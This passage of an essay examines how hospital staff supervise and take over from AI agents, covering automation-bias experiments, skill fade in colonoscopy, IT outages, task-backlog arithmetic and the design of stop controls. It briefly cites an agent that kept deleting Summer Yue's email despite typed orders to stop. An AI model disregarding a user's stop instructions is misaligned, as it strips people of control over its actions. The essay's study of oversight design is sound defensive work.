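Bainbridge drew on the factories and cockpits of her day, but recent medical experiments support her doubts about supervision. Psychologists call over-trust in automated advice automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, X-rays of the breast, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

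| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No patient depended on these ratings, and Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often. The experiment doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, though, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

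People can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In another study in the same review, ten breast-screening readers worked with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. In one trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate, serious errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who got error-free advice. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had received it.

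A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. ChatGPT's advice was again wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The physicians saw both cues together, so either could have made the difference. On a ward, the traffic light could be green for a dangerous dose if all the models read the same out-of-date chart.

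The design of the approval screen may matter as much as the warnings on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A nurse who can approve a dose with one click but needs ten to change it would be similarly tempted to leave a wrong dose uncorrected.

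In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 61 percent lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Training, selection or military culture could explain the difference. Earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in examining tissue samples.

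Replacing the agent with a colleague wouldn't remove the problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way.

### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviewed, covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software. The share of these procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced the software to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

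The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before using the software and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14. The software also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it.

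The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A drop of about a fifth in the odds of finding a growth would be within the statistical uncertainty of both, although they counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software when they were measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose agent has just failed, because the hospital's staff will have been using the agent until that day.

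### When the computers fail too

Taking over is harder when the same failure removes the tools people need. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and someone had to repair each one by hand. The failure gives an idea of how much a hospital can lose at once, although it did not involve AI agents.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 percent. The researchers detected them because they were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses from outside to look for cyberattacks. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 affected services they examined served patients directly, including health records, medical images and fetal monitoring. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible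 to identify. In the scans, 58 percent of the outages ended within six hours and about 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours.

An outside scan cannot show whether staff found a way round the problem, and Tully and colleagues did not measure harm to patients. The failed services on their list included on-call schedules, so a hospital that needed extra people to take over might have had trouble finding out whom to phone.

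Disruptions from cyberattacks last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average time on backup procedures after a successful attack at more than 24 days. Staff who can postpone a lot of work for six hours can't do so for three weeks.

The usual backup is paper. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* explains that staff then copy more information by hand, just when they lose the electronic checks that would catch a copying error. Mixing up patients and losing messages are particular risks.

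In an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), Lalmahomed, West and colleagues describe an eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit. The unit had prepared offline charts that staff could open on any networked computer, or print from designated backup machines if the whole network went down. The switch to paper worked and care continued. But the network was failing only in patches and the hospital had no general plan, so staff took longer to work out what had broken.

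Even a planned switch to a backup system can be slow. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a 90-minute shutdown of the main system at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. The shutdown took place at two in the morning, with advance notice and a backup ordering system. Staff issued 22 orders for drugs, tests and examinations, and each took nearly 19 minutes on average to complete. About 15 of those minutes passed before the receiving department had verified the order.

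Staff should find it easier to take over if they already use the backup forms. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes three Swedish emergency departments that normally recorded vital signs and urgent prescriptions on a paper sheet, so their staff already knew the form they would need when the records system stopped. Other hospitals have to rely on drills, which can at least reveal practical problems such as a backup printer with no paper. Nobody can say how much drills reduce harm because, as Tully and colleagues note, there is little general evidence on how downtime affects patients.

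### Forty tasks at once

Suppose an agent fails while it has 40 tasks open across several wards. Each task would take a person six minutes, and three staff are free. That is 240 minutes of work. If two of them take 13 tasks each and the third takes 14, the last task is finished after 84 minutes.

This is optimistic. If the staff first need 15 minutes to find out what is going on, the last task finishes at minute 99. New work also keeps arriving. Three people can complete 30 tasks an hour, so if 20 new ones arrive each hour,

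time to clear = 40 / (30 − 20) = 4 hours

If more than 30 arrive, the backlog never clears. This is a realistic danger because a hospital may well have bought the agent to handle more work than its staff could. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar backlog when hundreds of cars needed confirmation during the San Francisco power cut.

The order in which staff receive the tasks can matter more than the total time. Suppose four of the 40 are urgent and will harm a patient unless someone finishes them within 12 minutes:

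| Order of work | Average finish of the urgent tasks | Urgent tasks finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent first | 7.5 minutes | 4 of 4 |
| Random | 43 minutes | 0.6 of 4, on average |
| Oldest first, when the urgent tasks are the newest | 79.5 minutes | 0 of 4 |

The last of the 40 tasks finishes at minute 84 in every row. Putting the urgent tasks first delays the routine ones by an average of only four minutes compared with a random order.

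Whoever takes over has to know which tasks are urgent. Sorting 40 tasks at 15 seconds each would take a nurse ten minutes, which is most of the time available. Software outside the agent should therefore keep a current list of open tasks, with the time at which further delay to each becomes dangerous. The nurse still needs to glance through the list, because an agent working from stale information may have marked an urgent task as routine.

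A hospital can also limit the backlog before anything fails:

most tasks open at once = staff × (time limit − time to get oriented) / time per task

If tasks can wait 45 minutes, people need 15 minutes to get oriented, and each task takes 6 minutes, three ward staff can finish 3 × 30 / 6 = 15 tasks in time. If an agent has 40 such tasks open, the staff could not finish them all in time.

### A stop control that works

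Staff also need to be able to stop the agent, or they may end up working against it. Typed orders did not stop Summer Yue's agent from deleting her email, so a stop control should act on something outside the agent. For example, the drug cabinet can reject the agent's commands, or staff can cancel its credentials. Stopping all of the agent's work is often unnecessary and sometimes dangerous. Eurasia Review suggests asking vendors whether a customer can revoke an agent's permission to spend money while it keeps reading records and preparing drafts.

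The stop control must also work when the cloud or the sign-in service is down. The backup application must too, but Eurasia Review warns that it may depend on the same sign-in service. Remote-access tools and private networks were among the services that failed in the CrowdStrike outage, so a manager at home might have been unable to use a stop button that relied on them. A physical switch on the cabinet, or a local account that needs no network, avoids this problem.

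Stopping the agent leaves its work half done, so the person who takes over needs a record to continue from. The record should list what is in progress, what is waiting and until when, and the standing instructions and unconfirmed actions that belong in any handover. Staff have to be able to read it during the outage, perhaps from a copy printed every 15 minutes.

It also helps to decide in advance who may use the control. A nurse who expects to be blamed for the delay may hesitate to stop the agent, so a sensible rule would let anyone on duty stop it but only a named person restart it. Eurasia Review argues for these controls but does not report a trial of them. A hospital can test its own controls in an afternoon by disconnecting the network and trying to stop the agent.

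### If nobody else can do the work

The comparison so far assumes a service with enough competent people, which many services lack. For a short-staffed service such as the emergency centre in Lyon County, Kansas, the fair comparison is between an agent that sometimes fails and work that people do late or not at all.

Sánchez's review has strong evidence that AI can relieve shortages in some narrow tasks. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Another system, working without a specialist, screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease and detected 87 percent of cases. A specialist who never missed a case but could see only half the patients would detect 50 percent.

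Keeping a doctor involved doesn't always improve the result. In a trial with 50 physicians and six written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent for their reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Written cases don't test whether a model would miss what a doctor would see at the bedside, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that supervision makes an agent safer.

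Using an agent also leaves less work undone, even if the agent is sometimes unavailable. If 50 tasks arrive each hour and staff can do 30, 20 go undone every hour. If an agent does those 20 and is unavailable 1 percent of the time, they go undone in only 1 hour out of 100.

This counts tasks rather than harm. Overworked staff presumably leave the least urgent work undone, while a failing agent drops whatever it had open. The agent also has to do its work well. A commercial sepsis-prediction model ran in hundreds of US hospitals before an independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The benefit also depends on keeping the staff. If the hospital dismisses one of the three because the agent is doing well, the 40 tasks take 120 minutes to clear instead of 84.

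### What each view asks of people

The colonoscopy software only gives advice, marking a spot on the screen and leaving the doctor to decide what to do. If the Polish result is right, limiting an agent to advice doesn't keep people in practice, and staff would need to work regularly without the agent. They would still find it easier to take over than staff whose agent acts on its own, because they have been carrying out the actions themselves and would have fewer half-finished tasks to sort out.

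With limited action, software can cap the agent's open tasks at a number that the people who would take over can handle. Approval gates are less reassuring because they require staff to do, many times a day, the kind of checking that people did poorly in these experiments.

Tane's agent-first scheme is very close to the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, in which the person gets the hardest cases and the least practice. It is reasonable where stopping does little harm or the work can wait. It is also easier to defend where calls would otherwise go unanswered, if the service uses some of the staff time it saves for training.

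A trial could compare three groups of staff in simulators. Two groups would have used an agent for at least six months, one working without it for an hour in every shift and the other using it throughout. The third would never have had an agent and would work at the staffing level the service could actually afford. In the drills, testers would stop the agent without warning, and half the time they would also shut down the records and sign-in systems. They would count the urgent tasks that each group finished late, did wrongly or never finished, both in the drills and on ordinary days.

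The trial would need about 820 urgent tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change as large as the Polish one, from 28 to 22 percent. At four tasks per drill, each group would need about 205 drills, and more in practice because tasks in the same drill are not independent. Several hospitals would therefore have to share the drills.

Supporters of agent-first systems should expect the group without an agent to do worst overall, even after counting the drills. If Bainbridge is right, staff who never practised would miss the most deadlines once the agent stopped. Both predictions could be correct, in which case a hospital should keep the agent and pay for the drills.
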